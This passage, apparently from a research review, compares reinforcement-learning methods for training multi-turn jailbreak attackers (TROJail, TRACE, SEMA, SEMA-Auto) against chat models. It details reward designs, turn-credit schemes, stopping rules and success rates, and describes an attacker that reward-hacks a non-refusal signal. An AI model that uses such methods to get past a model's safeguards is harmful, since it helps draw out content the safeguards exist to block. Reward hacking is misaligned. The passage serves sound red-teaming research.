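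MJ reached an average of 98.26% on the same four models and three test sets, compared with TROJail's published 86.23%. Park and colleagues also used a newer attacker model, Qwen3-4B, and a different classifier for training, so this difference doesn't show that similarity is unnecessary. Their own comparison of training methods is more informative because it kept the rest of the setup the same. When they gave every turn the credit for the last reply, the attacker still averaged about 95.9% with three attempts per goal.

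The attacker that Xiong and colleagues trained on outcomes alone averaged 81.43%. The two outcome-only attackers differ by about 14 points, roughly three times what TROJail's process rewards added. Separate credit for each turn did help MJ more when it had only one attempt per goal, raising success by about 4 points. Park and colleagues also found that crediting a turn only for its immediate reply lowered success with three attempts from 97.26% to 90.58% on the model used in training. This supports counting the turns that follow, as TROJail does, whatever signal is used to score them.

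## Penalising off-topic turns only in failed attacks: TRACE

TROJail scores a turn by the replies that follow it, so an off-topic turn can get credit for progress that would have happened anyway. In May 2026, He and colleagues introduced TRACE, an attacker designed to correct this. In successful attacks, they estimate how much each turn contributed by deleting it. In failed attacks, they look for turns that strayed from the goal, or that were too blunt or too mild for their place in the conversation.

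TRACE starts from the same small model as TROJail, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and trains on the same 520 AdvBench goals. It makes eight attempts at each goal, with up to five turns each, and GRPO converts the final scores into an outcome advantage. TRACE then adjusts this advantage for each turn:

turn advantage = multiplier × outcome advantage − refusal penalty

The multipliers average 1 over a conversation, so they move credit or blame between turns without changing the overall amount.

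### Deleting one turn at a time

The deletion test has four steps:

1. Remove one exchange before the last turn (a question and its reply) and leave a note that a round of dialogue is missing.
2. Keep everything else, including the attacker's last question.
3. Have the target answer the last question again.
4. Judge the new reply and compare the result with the original.

Suppose the attacker asks the museum chatbot about the quiz, the bronzes, the lamp and the bird, and the chatbot names the heron. If the chatbot still names the heron after the exchange about the bronzes is removed, that exchange was redundant. If removing the exchange about the lamp stops the chatbot from naming the heron, that exchange was critical.

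He and colleagues found the following shares:

| Original result | Result after deletion | Label for the turn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Failure | Critical | 47.1% of turns in successful attacks |
| Success | Success | Redundant | 52.9% of turns in successful attacks |
| Failure | Failure | Neutral | 94.1% of turns in failed attacks |
| Failure | Success | Safety-critical | 5.9% of turns in failed attacks |

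Ordinary GRPO rewards the redundant turns as much as the critical ones. In failed attacks, the test gives nearly every turn the same label, so it can't show where a conversation went wrong. He et al. don't use the test on failed attacks because, they argue, these mix several kinds of error.

### The limits of one regenerated reply

Each label depends on a single new reply. The target runs at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token, but results can still vary. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, ran a similar test on ordinary tasks such as coding and mathematics. They replaced one of the model's earlier replies with a neutral word and regenerated the replies that followed. They then repeated 60 replacements that had large effects twice more each at temperature 0. Only 43 gave the same kind of result (better, worse or unchanged) all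 three times.

This variation probably inflates the share of critical turns. An attack ends at the first reply the judge accepts, so some successes are lucky and would fail if the last reply were regenerated, even with no turns deleted. The test would count those failures as effects of the deletion. Regenerating the last reply from the full conversation would provide a baseline. Li and colleagues did this for 40 conversations, but He and colleagues report no such control. The 5.9% of failures that became successes could also be mostly due to chance.

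More replies would not solve other problems. If the attacker asks about the lamp twice, deleting either question alone may change nothing, so both look redundant even though one was necessary. The last question may also refer to "that bird", which makes little sense once the exchange that mentioned the bird is deleted.

The test also keeps later turns, even if they depended on the deleted one. Without the opening question about the quiz, the attacker might never have reached the exchange about the lamp. Because the test keeps that exchange after deleting the opening question, the question can look redundant. Li and colleagues partly avoided this problem by regenerating the later replies, though they kept the later questions.

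He and colleagues describe the test as an approximation, but it does query the real target again. Some related methods in the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* instead rely on a language model's prediction of how the conversation would have gone.

*LOTAPO* (2026), a method for training search agents, deletes turns in the same way but measures the change in the probability of a known correct answer. This avoids judging a single sampled reply. The measure would work for the museum quiz, where the answer is "heron", but most goals in jailbreak tests have no single correct answer.

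### Sharing out the credit for a success

For training, TRACE uses the drop in the judge's score rather than the four labels. It normalises the drops within the conversation and converts them into shares that add up to 1. The last turn always gets a multiplier of 1, and each earlier turn gets:

multiplier = 0.6 + 0.4 × number of earlier turns × share

Here is how this would work for the successful museum conversation, with an original score of 0.95 and invented scores after each deletion:

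| Deleted turn | New score | Drop | Share | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The quiz | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.72 |
| The bronzes | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.71 |
| The lamp | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 1.57 |

The lamp question gets more than twice as much credit as the detour. But the detour still gets 71% of the credit ordinary GRPO would have given it, and no multiplier can fall below 0.6. TRACE therefore gives less credit for drifting in a successful attack, but still encourages it.

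Normalising can also magnify meaningless differences. A three-turn conversation has only two turns to compare. The one with the larger drop gets about 1.30 and the other about 0.70, whether the drops differ by 0.9 or 0.001.

### Two ways to fail, and how they vary by target

Failed attacks tend to show either premature exposure or harmfulness drift, in which the attacker's later questions become harmless. He et al. attribute the drift partly to the target's replies. If the museum chatbot says that it keeps answers secret to be fair to other visitors, the attacker may ask about fairness and never return to the bird.

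What counts as too early or too mild depends on the target. Before training TRACE, He and colleagues trained an ordinary GRPO attacker against each target and had a guard model, Qwen3Guard, label the turns of its successful attacks as safe, controversial or unsafe:

| Target | First turn safe | First turn unsafe | Fifth turn safe | Fifth turn unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78% | 14% | 6% | 80% |
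| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 31% | 13% | 47% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 87% | 2% | 20% | 46% |

Successful attacks on GPT-oss-20B started more cautiously than those on Qwen and often stayed milder to the end. Failed attacks on GPT-oss-20B were also more likely to drift into safe questions late in the conversation.

The harmfulness penalty compares a turn's label with these shares:

harmfulness penalty = max(0, sum of the squared shares − share of this label)

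For the first turn against Qwen, the squared shares add up to 0.78² + 0.08² + 0.14², or about 0.63. The penalty for an unsafe opening is therefore 0.63 − 0.14 = 0.49, and a safe opening has no penalty because its share, 0.78, is above 0.63. The penalty for a safe fifth turn is 0.60 against Qwen and 0.17 against GPT-oss-20B. It is smaller against GPT-oss-20B, even though failed attacks on that model have more safe late turns, because successful attacks on it often have them too.

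Since a safe label doesn't show whether a question is on topic, TRACE also needs a penalty for leaving the goal.

### A floor instead of a steady rise

The relevance penalty compares each of the attacker's turns with the goal:

relevance penalty = max(0, (*L* − *E*) / *L*)

*E* is the cosine similarity between the turn and the goal. *L* is a floor, the 25th percentile of that similarity among successful attacks on the same target at the same turn. With *L* = 0.5, a turn with *E* = 0.3 receives a penalty of (0.5 − 0.3) / 0.5 = 0.4, and one with *E* = 0.6 receives none.

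The floors come from the same preliminary GRPO runs:

| Target | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 | Turn 4 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| GPT-oss-20B | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.32 |

A third question with a similarity of 0.3 receives a penalty of 0.4 when the target is Qwen but only about 0.06 when it is GPT-oss-20B, so the same drift can be penalised heavily on one target and only slightly on another.

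Chain of Attack requires similarity to rise at every turn, and TROJail gives similarity more weight later in the conversation. Under TRACE's rule, a question above the similarity floor gains nothing by moving closer to the goal. This allows moderate detours and gives the attacker no reason to repeat the goal. However, a blunt demand for the quiz answer also gets a relevance penalty of 0, so only the other penalties can discourage premature exposure.

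These figures do not rise strongly, and He and colleagues argue that this challenges the assumption behind TROJail. But TROJail's evidence came from replies, which can become more specific even when the three questions about the lamp are equally close to the goal.

The floors for later turns also come from a different set of conversations. A conversation ends when the attack succeeds, so only attacks that needed all five turns contribute to the floor for the fifth turn. These may be attacks on harder goals, where a less direct approach works better.

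Scoring the questions ties the penalty more closely to what the attacker wrote. If the chatbot refuses a good question about the bird, the refusal may have little in common with the goal, even though the attacker stayed on topic. TROJail's similarity reward would be low in that case, but TRACE's relevance penalty would be 0. Like DialTree's topic filter, TRACE misses drift in the replies and scores follow-up questions without their context.

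The floor also depends on how the preliminary attacker behaved. By definition, about a quarter of the turns in its successful attacks fell below the floor, so the penalty will sometimes apply to questions that could have worked.

### Where the blame goes

TRACE adds the harmfulness and relevance penalties and calculates a multiplier for each turn of a failed attack:

multiplier = 0.6 + 0.4 × turn's penalty / mean penalty in the conversation

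Suppose the attacker drifts from the quiz to metal casting. The similarities below are invented, and the floors are those for Qwen. The harmfulness penalty is 0 throughout, and the outcome advantage is −1.

| Turn | Subject | *E* | *L* | Relevance penalty | Multiplier | Turn advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The quiz | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| 2 | The Roman gallery | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
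| 3 | The bronzes | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.3 | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| 4 | Metal casting | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 1.6 | −1.6 |

In the similar example for TROJail, the harmless opening question got the largest penalty. Here the two off-topic turns get the largest penalties, although the turn about metal casting gets a larger one than the turn about the bronzes, where the drift began. The opening question still gets −0.6, even though it did not cause the failure.

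The multiplier depends on how a turn compares with others in the same conversation. If every question strays equally far, each multiplier is 1, and the attacker gets the same penalty as under ordinary GRPO. If only one question in five falls below its floor, even slightly, its multiplier is 2.6.

When all attempts at a goal fail, the best one still gets a positive advantage, because the outcome reward is a continuous score. Under the published formulas, a multiplier of 1.6 would then reinforce the question about metal casting more strongly than the question about the quiz, which is the opposite of what He and colleagues intended. This should happen mostly on hard goals, where an attacker has few successes to learn from.

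### What each part added

He and colleagues trained several versions of the attacker against each target and tested them on 159 HarmBench goals, 55 from JailbreakBench and 200 from WildJailbreak. These are the success rates with one attempt per goal, averaged over the three test sets:

| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-oss-20B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.01% | 23.23% | 20.77% | 29.01% |
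| Ordinary GRPO | 80.15% | 71.90% | 65.07% | 72.37% |
| With success-side credit | 86.20% | 73.57% | 72.57% | 77.45% |
| With success-side and failure-side credit | 87.78% | 79.79% | 77.17% | 81.58% |
| Full TRACE, with refusal penalty | 90.94% | 82.63% | 81.31% | 84.96% |

Ordinary GRPO accounts for most of the improvement over the untrained model. Success-side credit then adds 5.1 points, failure-side credit 4.1 and the refusal penalty 3.4. Each gain is small enough that it could be partly due to variation between training runs, which He and colleagues did not measure. But each column comes from separately trained attackers, and every addition raised the scores in all three columns. If an addition had no effect, all three scores would rise by chance about one time in eight.

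The 4.1-point gain from failure-side credit comes from the harmfulness and relevance penalties together. He et al. never tested the relevance penalty alone, and their additional ablation varies only the refusal penalty, so the relevance penalty could account for most of the gain or none of it.

That ablation does show drawbacks to the refusal penalty, which makes the attacker more aggressive in the middle of the conversation and more dependent on the model it trained against. An attacker trained on Qwen succeeded on 66.2% of goals against GPT-oss-20B without the penalty, but on only 41.4% with it. He and colleagues therefore left the penalty out of a version trained on two targets at once, which averaged 87.10%.

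After training, the TRACE attacker asked fewer safe questions in the late turns of failed attacks than the GRPO attacker did. This is direct evidence of less harmfulness drift, but Qwen3Guard supplied the training labels, so the attacker may partly have learned to fit that model's labels. Nobody measured whether its questions also stayed closer to the goal.

Conversation length is harder to interpret. Success-side credit shortened the average conversation from 2.77 to 2.65 turns, which He and colleagues take as a sign that the attacker wasted fewer turns. But a conversation ends when the attack succeeds, so a higher success rate could shorten the average even if the attacker used its turns in the same way. With failure-side credit, the average rose to 3.18 turns even though the success rate rose again, which fits their view that the attacker learned to prepare more carefully.

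The gap between two other judges' scores gives a rough indication of drift. Llama Guard 4 is a safety classifier, while He and colleagues had GPT-4o accept only replies that directly answered the original request. TROJail averaged 71.44% with Llama Guard 4 and 62.41% with GPT-4o, and full TRACE averaged 81.46% and 80.65%. TRACE's smaller gap could mean that fewer of its harmful replies were off topic. The gap is not a reliable measure, though, because ActorAttack, which seemed to drift a lot in the SEMA tests, scored higher with GPT-4o (41.23%) than with Llama Guard 4 (38.32%).

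### Why TROJail scored below ordinary GRPO

When He and colleagues retested TROJail, its average attack success rate was 69.97%, 2.4 points below ordinary GRPO. Xiong and colleagues, however, had found that their process rewards added 4.8 points. These two sets of figures differ in several ways, and Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) warn in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that researchers often draw conclusions from attack success rates that are not comparable.

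The number of attempts explains much of the difference in level. Xiong and colleagues allowed three attempts per goal, while the 69.97% is for one attempt. He and colleagues' three-attempt results for TROJail on HarmBench almost match the originals, at 91.78% and 92.00% against Qwen and 83.65% and 84.50% against Llama. The retest therefore seems to have reproduced TROJail well. But Xiong and colleagues list a temperature of 0 for evaluation. If they used it for the attacker too, their three attempts would have been nearly identical, and the match could be a coincidence.

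Attempts alone can't explain why TROJail fell behind ordinary GRPO, since both had one attempt in that comparison. The two studies used different targets, however, and the effect of TROJail's process rewards varied widely between them:

| Target | Change from process rewards, Xiong and colleagues | Change from process rewards, He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.4 points | −10.5 points |
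| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.2 points | −1.4 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | +12.4 points | Not tested |
| Mistral-7B | +5.3 points | Not tested |
| GPT-oss-20B | Not tested | +4.7 points |

Llama and Qwen are the only models tested in both studies, and Xiong et al. found almost no benefit on either. He et al. did not test Gemma or Mistral, where Xiong et al. found the largest benefit, and they found a gain on GPT-oss-20B. The difference on Qwen is too small to matter, especially as He et al. give three different JailbreakBench figures for TROJail on that model, from 78.18% to 83.64%. The only substantial conflict is therefore on Llama.

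The test goals probably don't explain it. Both studies used HarmBench and JailbreakBench, although He and colleagues replaced StrongREJECT with WildJailbreak. Against Llama, TROJail trailed ordinary GRPO on all three of their test sets, by 7.5 points on HarmBench, 18.2 on JailbreakBench and 5.8 on WildJailbreak.

Differences in training are a more likely cause. He and colleagues trained TROJail with its official code for 260 steps, but they trained ordinary GRPO in their own software for 130 steps with other settings. Xiong and colleagues, for example, trained at a lower temperature and with a small penalty for moving away from the original model. He and colleagues switched that penalty off. The two methods in the retest therefore differ in more than the process rewards, and a single unlucky training run could account for much of the 10.5 points.

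The choice of judge could also matter. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight ways of judging the same replies and found that the choice could change the success rate and, in one comparison, which model looked more robust. Both TROJail studies used the HarmBench classifier for their main results. He and colleagues also scored TROJail and TRACE with other judges, and TRACE stayed ahead. They did not report those scores for ordinary GRPO, so it is unknown whether GRPO would still beat TROJail under another judge.

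The retest is weak evidence against rewarding similarity, because TROJail's process rewards also include a term for harmfulness and refusals, and either that term or the similarity reward could have caused the loss on Llama. Later studies have not settled which. Park and colleagues copied TROJail's published figures instead of running it again. Feng and colleagues retrained TRACE with its official code but did not test the relevance penalty separately.

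## Scoring the final answer against the goal: SEMA and SEMA-Auto

TROJail and TRACE both have to judge unfinished conversations, and it isn't clear that their similarity measures reduce drift. SEMA, which Feng and colleagues posted in February 2026 and published at the machine learning conference ICLR, avoids the first problem because its training reward depends only on the final reply. Its attacker also writes every turn before the conversation starts, so evasive replies can't pull it away from the goal. SEMA-Auto, introduced in October 2026 by a team with several of the same members, lets its attacker read the replies but scores them the same way as SEMA.

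### Writing every turn in advance

Planning the questions in advance simplifies training because SEMA's attacker only has to learn which plans work, while an interactive attacker has to learn what to ask after every reply the target might give. The SEMA attacker's instructions require the last question, read in context, to have the same answer as the goal, but the earlier questions can be about something else.

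Feng and colleagues first fine-tune the attacker to write complete plans reliably, then train it with reinforcement learning. In the main configuration, the attacker writes 28 plans for each goal, a program runs each plan against Llama-3.1-8B, and GRPO compares the rewards for the 28 final replies. Three passes through 416 AdvBench goals produce 34,944 conversations.

### Why alignment multiplies the other scores

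A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, compares each final reply with the goal and gives it three scores from 0 to 10, which the program divides by 10:

- **Alignment** is how well the reply addresses the goal.
- **Risk** is how far the content of the reply breaks laws, safety policies or ethical norms.
- **Detail** is how thorough and specific the reply is.

The reward combines them:

reward = ½ × alignment × (risk + detail)

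Suppose one museum conversation ends with a long account of the secret exhibition, and another ends with a short reply that names the heron. With invented scores, the rewards would be:

| Final reply | Alignment | Risk | Detail | Reward | Reward without alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describes the secret exhibition | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.085 | 0.85 |
| Names the heron | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.60 |

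Without the alignment factor, the attacker would get a higher reward for the wrong secret than for the right one. Averaging the three scores would rank the replies correctly, but only narrowly, at 0.70 to 0.60. Multiplying by the alignment score works better because the reward can never exceed that score, so the exhibition reply can't get more than 0.1, however harmful and detailed it is. In PE-CoA's weighted sum, by contrast, a good fit with the conversation pattern could make up for drift.

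The formula resembles an earlier one for judging attacks. The rubric in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) rates whether a reply refuses, how convincing it is and how specific it is. As *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) sets it out, the final score is:

score = (1 − refusal) × (specificity + convincingness) / 2

The refusal factor is either 1 or 0, and any refusal gets a score of 0. But this factor doesn't penalize an answer that drifts off topic without refusing, such as a specific and convincing lecture on Roman bronzes. SEMA uses a graded alignment score in place of this factor, which lowers the reward for both drift and refusals.

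Feng and colleagues give the evaluator six scored examples that show how to treat each kind of failure. In one, the reply discusses the ethics and consequences of a request at length instead of carrying it out. It scores 0.1 for alignment, 0.1 for risk and 0.9 for detail, which gives a reward of 0.05. Two refusals that suggest lawful alternatives would earn 0.075 and 0.04, so drift and refusal are about equally bad for the attacker. If the reward left out alignment, the drifting reply would earn 0.50 and the refusals 0.25 and 0.20, and an attacker that couldn't succeed would do best to drift.

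The evaluator processes whole replies, so it can distinguish a paragraph about birds in Roman art from one that names the bird on the lamp, a difference that a similarity score may miss. It costs more to run, although the bill for SEMA's main training run was only $19.17. Replacing GPT-4.1-mini with the stronger GPT-5.1 raised average success on AdvBench from 67.5% to 70.3% under the LLM classifier, while success on HarmBench barely changed, at 37.9% and 37.5%. The method doesn't seem to need an especially strong evaluator, but nobody has tested it with a much weaker one.

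Like any outcome reward, SEMA's gives every turn in a plan the same credit.

### What the attacker learns without the alignment score

To test the reward, Feng and colleagues trained smaller attackers with parts of it removed. The attacker was Qwen2.5-3B and the training target Llama-3.2-3B. They then averaged the results on AdvBench over three target models, using the LLM classifier, which accepts only replies that satisfy the goal, and the no-refusal judge:

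| Training reward | Success rate | Replies without a refusal phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 67.5% | 86.9% |
| No alignment score | 50.4% | Above 86.9% |
| Non-refusal only | 0% | 100% |

Removing alignment lowered the success rate by 17 points even though the target refused less often. The share of replies that neither refused nor satisfied the classifier was at least 19% in the full version and at least 36% without alignment.

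This is the best evidence so far that a training signal reduces drift. In the tests of DialTree, TROJail and TRACE, more refusals could have explained the lower success. Here refusals decreased, so other kinds of failure must have increased. Vague replies and judge errors could account for part of the change. Feng and colleagues don't say how much results vary between training runs, but 17 points is more than the variation Guo and colleagues measured for DialTree.

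The last row of the table is a case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing what its trainers intended. Feng and colleagues rewarded the attacker whenever the target's reply contained no refusal phrase. The attacker learned to ask harmless questions, such as how to write algorithms. The target answered them all, but the answers had nothing to do with the goals.

GRPO makes this hard to avoid. Suppose the attacker makes four attempts at the museum goal. Three ask about opening hours and get an answer, and one asks about the bird and gets a refusal. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, so each attempt about opening hours gets an advantage of 0.58, and the only attempt on topic gets −1.73. Harmless questions are also much easier to find than successful attacks, so the attacker soon asks mostly harmless questions.

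The version without alignment is a milder case. Risk still counts for half the reward, so the attacker is rewarded for harmful replies even if they don't meet the original goal. A fully detailed but harmless reply would also earn 0.5.

The attacker could also hack the full reward by finding replies that GPT-4.1-mini overrates. The final tests use other judges, so these replies are less likely to be counted as successes. But the LLM classifier runs on GPT-4o-mini, which is from the same developer and may share some of GPT-4.1-mini's mistakes.

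### Why seven turns beat ten

Feng and colleagues also trained attackers with limits of one, three, five, seven and ten turns. Success against Qwen2.5-3B rose as the limit increased to seven turns, then fell at ten. They suspect that a 3-billion-parameter attacker can't reliably write good ten-turn plans, so it has fewer good attempts to learn from.

The length limit on plans is another possible cause. The attacker had 500 tokens for the whole plan, which allows about 71 per turn with seven turns but only 50 with ten. If a plan runs out of tokens, it loses its last question, the only one whose reply is scored.

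A longer plan also requires predicting more of the chatbot's replies. By the tenth question, the chatbot may have said so much about bronzes that "the bird" no longer clearly means the one on the lamp. DialTree's results still peaked at five turns even though it uses the replies, so planning ahead can't be the only reason longer conversations stop helping.

### Bringing the replies back without the drift

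SEMA can't rephrase a question that didn't work, and it finishes its plan even if it has already succeeded. SEMA-Auto uses each reply to decide whether to stop or send another question.

This brings back the risk of drift. When Feng and colleagues let an untrained model attack interactively, its later turns gradually became harmless requests. The model also usually failed to build on promising replies. When a reply scored between 0.7 and 0.9, close to success, the next one scored lower 65.7% of the time and higher only 23.1% of the time. They attribute this to the model being distracted by the target's safety-minded answers, after which it often repeated one question almost unchanged.

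Some of that decline would happen anyway, because a reply that scores 0.8 may have done so partly by chance, and the next one will then tend to score lower even if the attacker does nothing wrong. Still, He and colleagues also blamed the target's replies for drift.

Feng and colleagues therefore used planned conversations to teach the attacker how to behave in interactive ones:

1. The untrained attacker writes 16 plans for each goal without seeing any replies.
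2. A program runs the plans against Llama-3.1-8B and scores every reply with SEMA's reward.
3. If a reply reaches 0.9, the conversation ends there with a decision to stop. All other decisions are to continue.
4. The attacker learns from the finished conversations as if it had read each reply before writing the next turn.

In this training data, the target's replies may drift off topic, but the attacker's questions never follow them. Only 13% of the plans succeeded, so Feng and colleagues gave the failed plans less weight to prevent the attacker from learning to never stop. They also repeated the goal to the attacker before every turn, similar to how Dongre and colleagues tested reminders.

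After this first stage alone, the attacker succeeded on 32.2% of AdvBench goals, averaged over four target models, compared with 84.2% after reinforcement learning. Feng and colleagues didn't try interactive conversations as training data, so it's unknown how much drift the planned ones prevent.

### A stopping rule that drift can't trigger

The reward can't exceed the alignment score, so a reply can reach the threshold of 0.9 only if it is on topic, with an alignment of at least 0.9. The account of the secret exhibition had an alignment of 0.1, so it couldn't end the conversation. The short reply that named the heron wouldn't end it either, because its reward was 0.54. The attacker would keep asking for a fuller answer, which makes sense when the goal is to get instructions but not when it is to get a one-word quiz answer.

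The score is available only in training. In a real test, the attacker has to detect success by itself, without an in-loop judge. This avoids the inflated results that such judges can produce.

Feng and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The average conversation had 1.02 turns at a threshold of 0.7 and 2.47 at 0.95, but the final validation reward stayed between 0.919 and 0.937. With a low threshold, the attacker learned to make short attacks that it could end early. The threshold seems to affect the length of an attack much more than its quality, at least by the measure used in training.

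### Always stopping or never stopping

Within one or two updates of ordinary reinforcement learning, the attacker either always stopped after its first message or never stopped, and it didn't recover. Feng and colleagues call this decision collapse. Always stopping makes it a single-turn attacker, and never stopping means it can get the heron and then drift back to the bronzes.

The untrained model was already bad at deciding whether to stop. It stopped after 35.0% of outright refusals and continued after 56.9% of replies that fulfilled the goal but included a disclaimer. Changing the order of the two options in its instructions raised the share of decisions to stop from 3.9% to 44%, so the replies had little influence on its decisions.

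GRPO then made the problem permanent. Suppose the chatbot has named the heron and the attacker has a 1% chance of stopping. There is about a 75% chance (0.99²⁸) that the attacker doesn't stop in any of 28 attempts. A bonus for stopping would then be 0 in every attempt, so the attacker would learn nothing from it. This becomes more likely as stopping becomes rarer, which makes stopping harder to restore.

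The solution was to teach the decision separately. After each reply, the training program checks whether the score reached 0.9, which determines the correct decision, and calculates:

decision loss = −ln(probability of the correct decision)

At a 1% chance of stopping when it should stop, the loss is about 4.6. At 99% it is about 0.01. Reducing the loss makes stopping more likely even if no attempt has stopped. The program adds the decision loss to the reinforcement learning loss with a small weight, 0.007 in the main version:

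total loss = reinforcement learning loss + 0.007 × decision loss

Feng and colleagues measured the effect with balanced accuracy, the average of the attacker's accuracy when it should stop and when it should continue. An attacker that always does the same thing scores 0.5. The score was 0.597 without the decision loss and rose to 0.921 as the loss's weight increased. Attack success also improved at every weight they tried. They tested five alternatives, including penalties for long conversations and rewards for correct decisions, and nearly all collapsed or came close. The length penalty reached 0.724 with one attacker model but fell to 0.500 with another.

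### How well SEMA-Auto works

On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large open-weight model it had not trained against, SEMA-Auto succeeded on 76.0% of AdvBench goals in an average of 3.0 turns. SEMA succeeded on 54.8% in seven turns. X-Teaming, the best of the other interactive attackers, succeeded on 43.8% and averaged 3.7 turns.

Feng and colleagues also chose four models that strongly resisted existing attacks and trained separate versions of SEMA-Auto, SEMA and TRACE against each. These are the success rates on HarmBench with one attempt, according to the HarmBench classifier:

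| Target model | SEMA-Auto | SEMA | TRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 80.5% | 61.6% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 53.5% | 40.9% | 39.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 54.1% | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.4% | 26.4% | 3.8% |
| Average | 59.6% | 45.8% | 31.2% |

The average of 59.6% depends on this extra training. The version trained only against Llama-3.1-8B never exceeded 18.7% on the first three models, and Feng and colleagues don't report its result on GPT-6 Astra. A developer can let an attacker practise on its own model for tens of thousands of conversations, but an outsider doing the same might well attract attention. The figures are therefore better evidence of the weaknesses a determined safety team could find than of the risk from an attack copied from another model.

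The scores also depend on the judge. Under the stricter LLM classifier, SEMA-Auto's average on the same goals drops to 27.5% and SEMA's to 19.2%. On GPT-6 Astra, the two methods are nearly level, at 18.9% and 17.6%. Some of the replies that only the HarmBench classifier accepted may have missed the goal, although the two classifiers also disagree for other reasons, as they did on FlipAttack.

### Planning ahead or reading replies

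Planning the turns in advance keeps the target's replies from causing drift, but a plan can miss the goal from the start. In the tests on GPT-oss-20B, ActorAttack also wrote its turns in advance, so the target's replies can't have caused the harmless endings that looked so much like drift.

The comparison in *SEMA-Auto* includes attackers of both kinds. Here are the averages over five target models, counting either the last reply only or any of the first ten. The AdvBench figures come from the LLM classifier and the HarmBench figures from the HarmBench classifier:

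| Attacker | Reads replies? | AdvBench, last reply | AdvBench, any reply | HarmBench, last reply | HarmBench, any reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEMA-Auto | Yes | 82.6% | 87.0% | 82.2% | 88.8% |
| SEMA | No | 74.5% | 88.6% | 67.4% | 83.8% |
| TRACE | Yes | 53.5% | 56.7% | 67.9% | 72.1% |
| X-Teaming | Yes | 50.0% | 53.6% | 52.2% | 60.1% |
| TROJail | Yes | 21.3% | 25.2% | 40.4% | 43.5% |
| ActorAttack | No | 10.1% | 19.6% | 9.9% | 16.9% |

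Reading the target's replies clearly doesn't determine how well an attacker performs. The two best-performing attackers share a reward that scores the final reply against the goal. That can't fully explain their results, since TRACE and TROJail also learn from a classifier that is given the goal, and on HarmBench they have the advantage of being judged by that same classifier.

SEMA's results suggest that training matters more than planning. Feng and colleagues built two other attackers that wrote complete plans but learned from batches of saved attempts instead of continuous reinforcement learning. These attackers averaged 31.0% and 23.3% on AdvBench over three target models, compared with 80.1% for SEMA and 39.9% for Crescendo, which reads the target's replies.

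Much of SEMA-Auto's lead over SEMA comes from stopping once it gets the answer. When only the last reply counts, SEMA-Auto leads by 8 points on AdvBench and 15 on HarmBench. When any reply counts, it trails by 1.6 points on AdvBench and leads by 5 on HarmBench. So SEMA often gets the answer but continues to a last reply that doesn't contain it, more because it fails to detect success than because it drifts off topic.

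Counting a success in any reply favours SEMA, because it always runs for seven turns while SEMA-Auto usually stops much earlier. Feng and colleagues therefore compared the first three turns of each. SEMA-Auto led by 85.1% to 82.2% on AdvBench and by 86.2% to 75.3% on HarmBench. This comparison favours SEMA-Auto, because it cuts off SEMA's plans before their last question.

The evidence for reading replies is strongest on models the attacker has not trained against. On Llama-3.1-8B, which both had trained against, SEMA was slightly ahead of SEMA-Auto on AdvBench, by 79.0% to 77.5%. On DeepSeek-V4-Flash, SEMA-Auto was ahead by 21 points. A plan that worked on one chatbot may fail on another that interprets a question differently, and only an attacker that reads the reply can correct the misunderstanding. SEMA-Auto also uses more turns on harder targets, averaging 2.7 on Qwen2.5-3B and 6.3 on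 Gemini 3.5 Flash.

SEMA-Auto's questions also vary more within a conversation than SEMA's. The average cosine distance between them on AdvBench was 0.362, compared with 0.218 for SEMA, so SEMA seems to stay on topic partly by asking much the same thing each time. SEMA-Auto's higher success rate suggests that most of its variation is useful, though a larger distance could also be a sign of drift.

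SEMA and SEMA-Auto differ in more than whether they read replies. SEMA-Auto started from Qwen2.5-7B instead of Llama-3.1-8B and had a stronger evaluator in training. In MT-JailBench, Zhang and colleagues treat the quality of a plan and the ability to react to replies as separate parts of an attack, and a fair test of reading replies would change only the second. Such a test could train SEMA-Auto twice, once with the replies hidden, and then count how many failed conversations ended in refusals and how many had drifted. *SEMA-Auto* doesn't include the no-refusal judge that made it possible to compare refusals with drift for SEMA.

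## Where embedding similarity misjudges drift

SEMA uses a language model to compare each final reply with the goal. Chain of Attack and TROJail instead measure embedding similarity, which takes less compute but assumes that a reply whose embedding is close to the goal's also advances the goal.

Embedding similarity probably detects drift well when a conversation has moved far from the attacker's goal. *ADVERSA* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) describes an attacker that gradually abandoned its goal after about 15 turns and, by turns 20 to 30, was thanking the target for its thoughtful insights. Such messages have little in common with most goals, so they should get a low similarity score.

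Replies that stay near the subject are harder to score. Here are four that the museum chatbot might give, with invented similarities to the goal:

| Chatbot's reply | Does it help the attacker? | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't tell you which bird appears on the Roman lamp." | No | 0.90 |
| An account of how Roman lamp makers depicted birds | No | 0.75 |
| A long guide to the gallery that mentions the heron once | Yes, it gives the answer | 0.45 |
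| "The quiz is about the lamp in case four." | Yes, it prepares the next question | 0.40 |

Both useless replies score higher than both useful ones. I chose the numbers to make the problem obvious, but research on embeddings suggests that each of these errors can happen.

### A refusal that repeats the request

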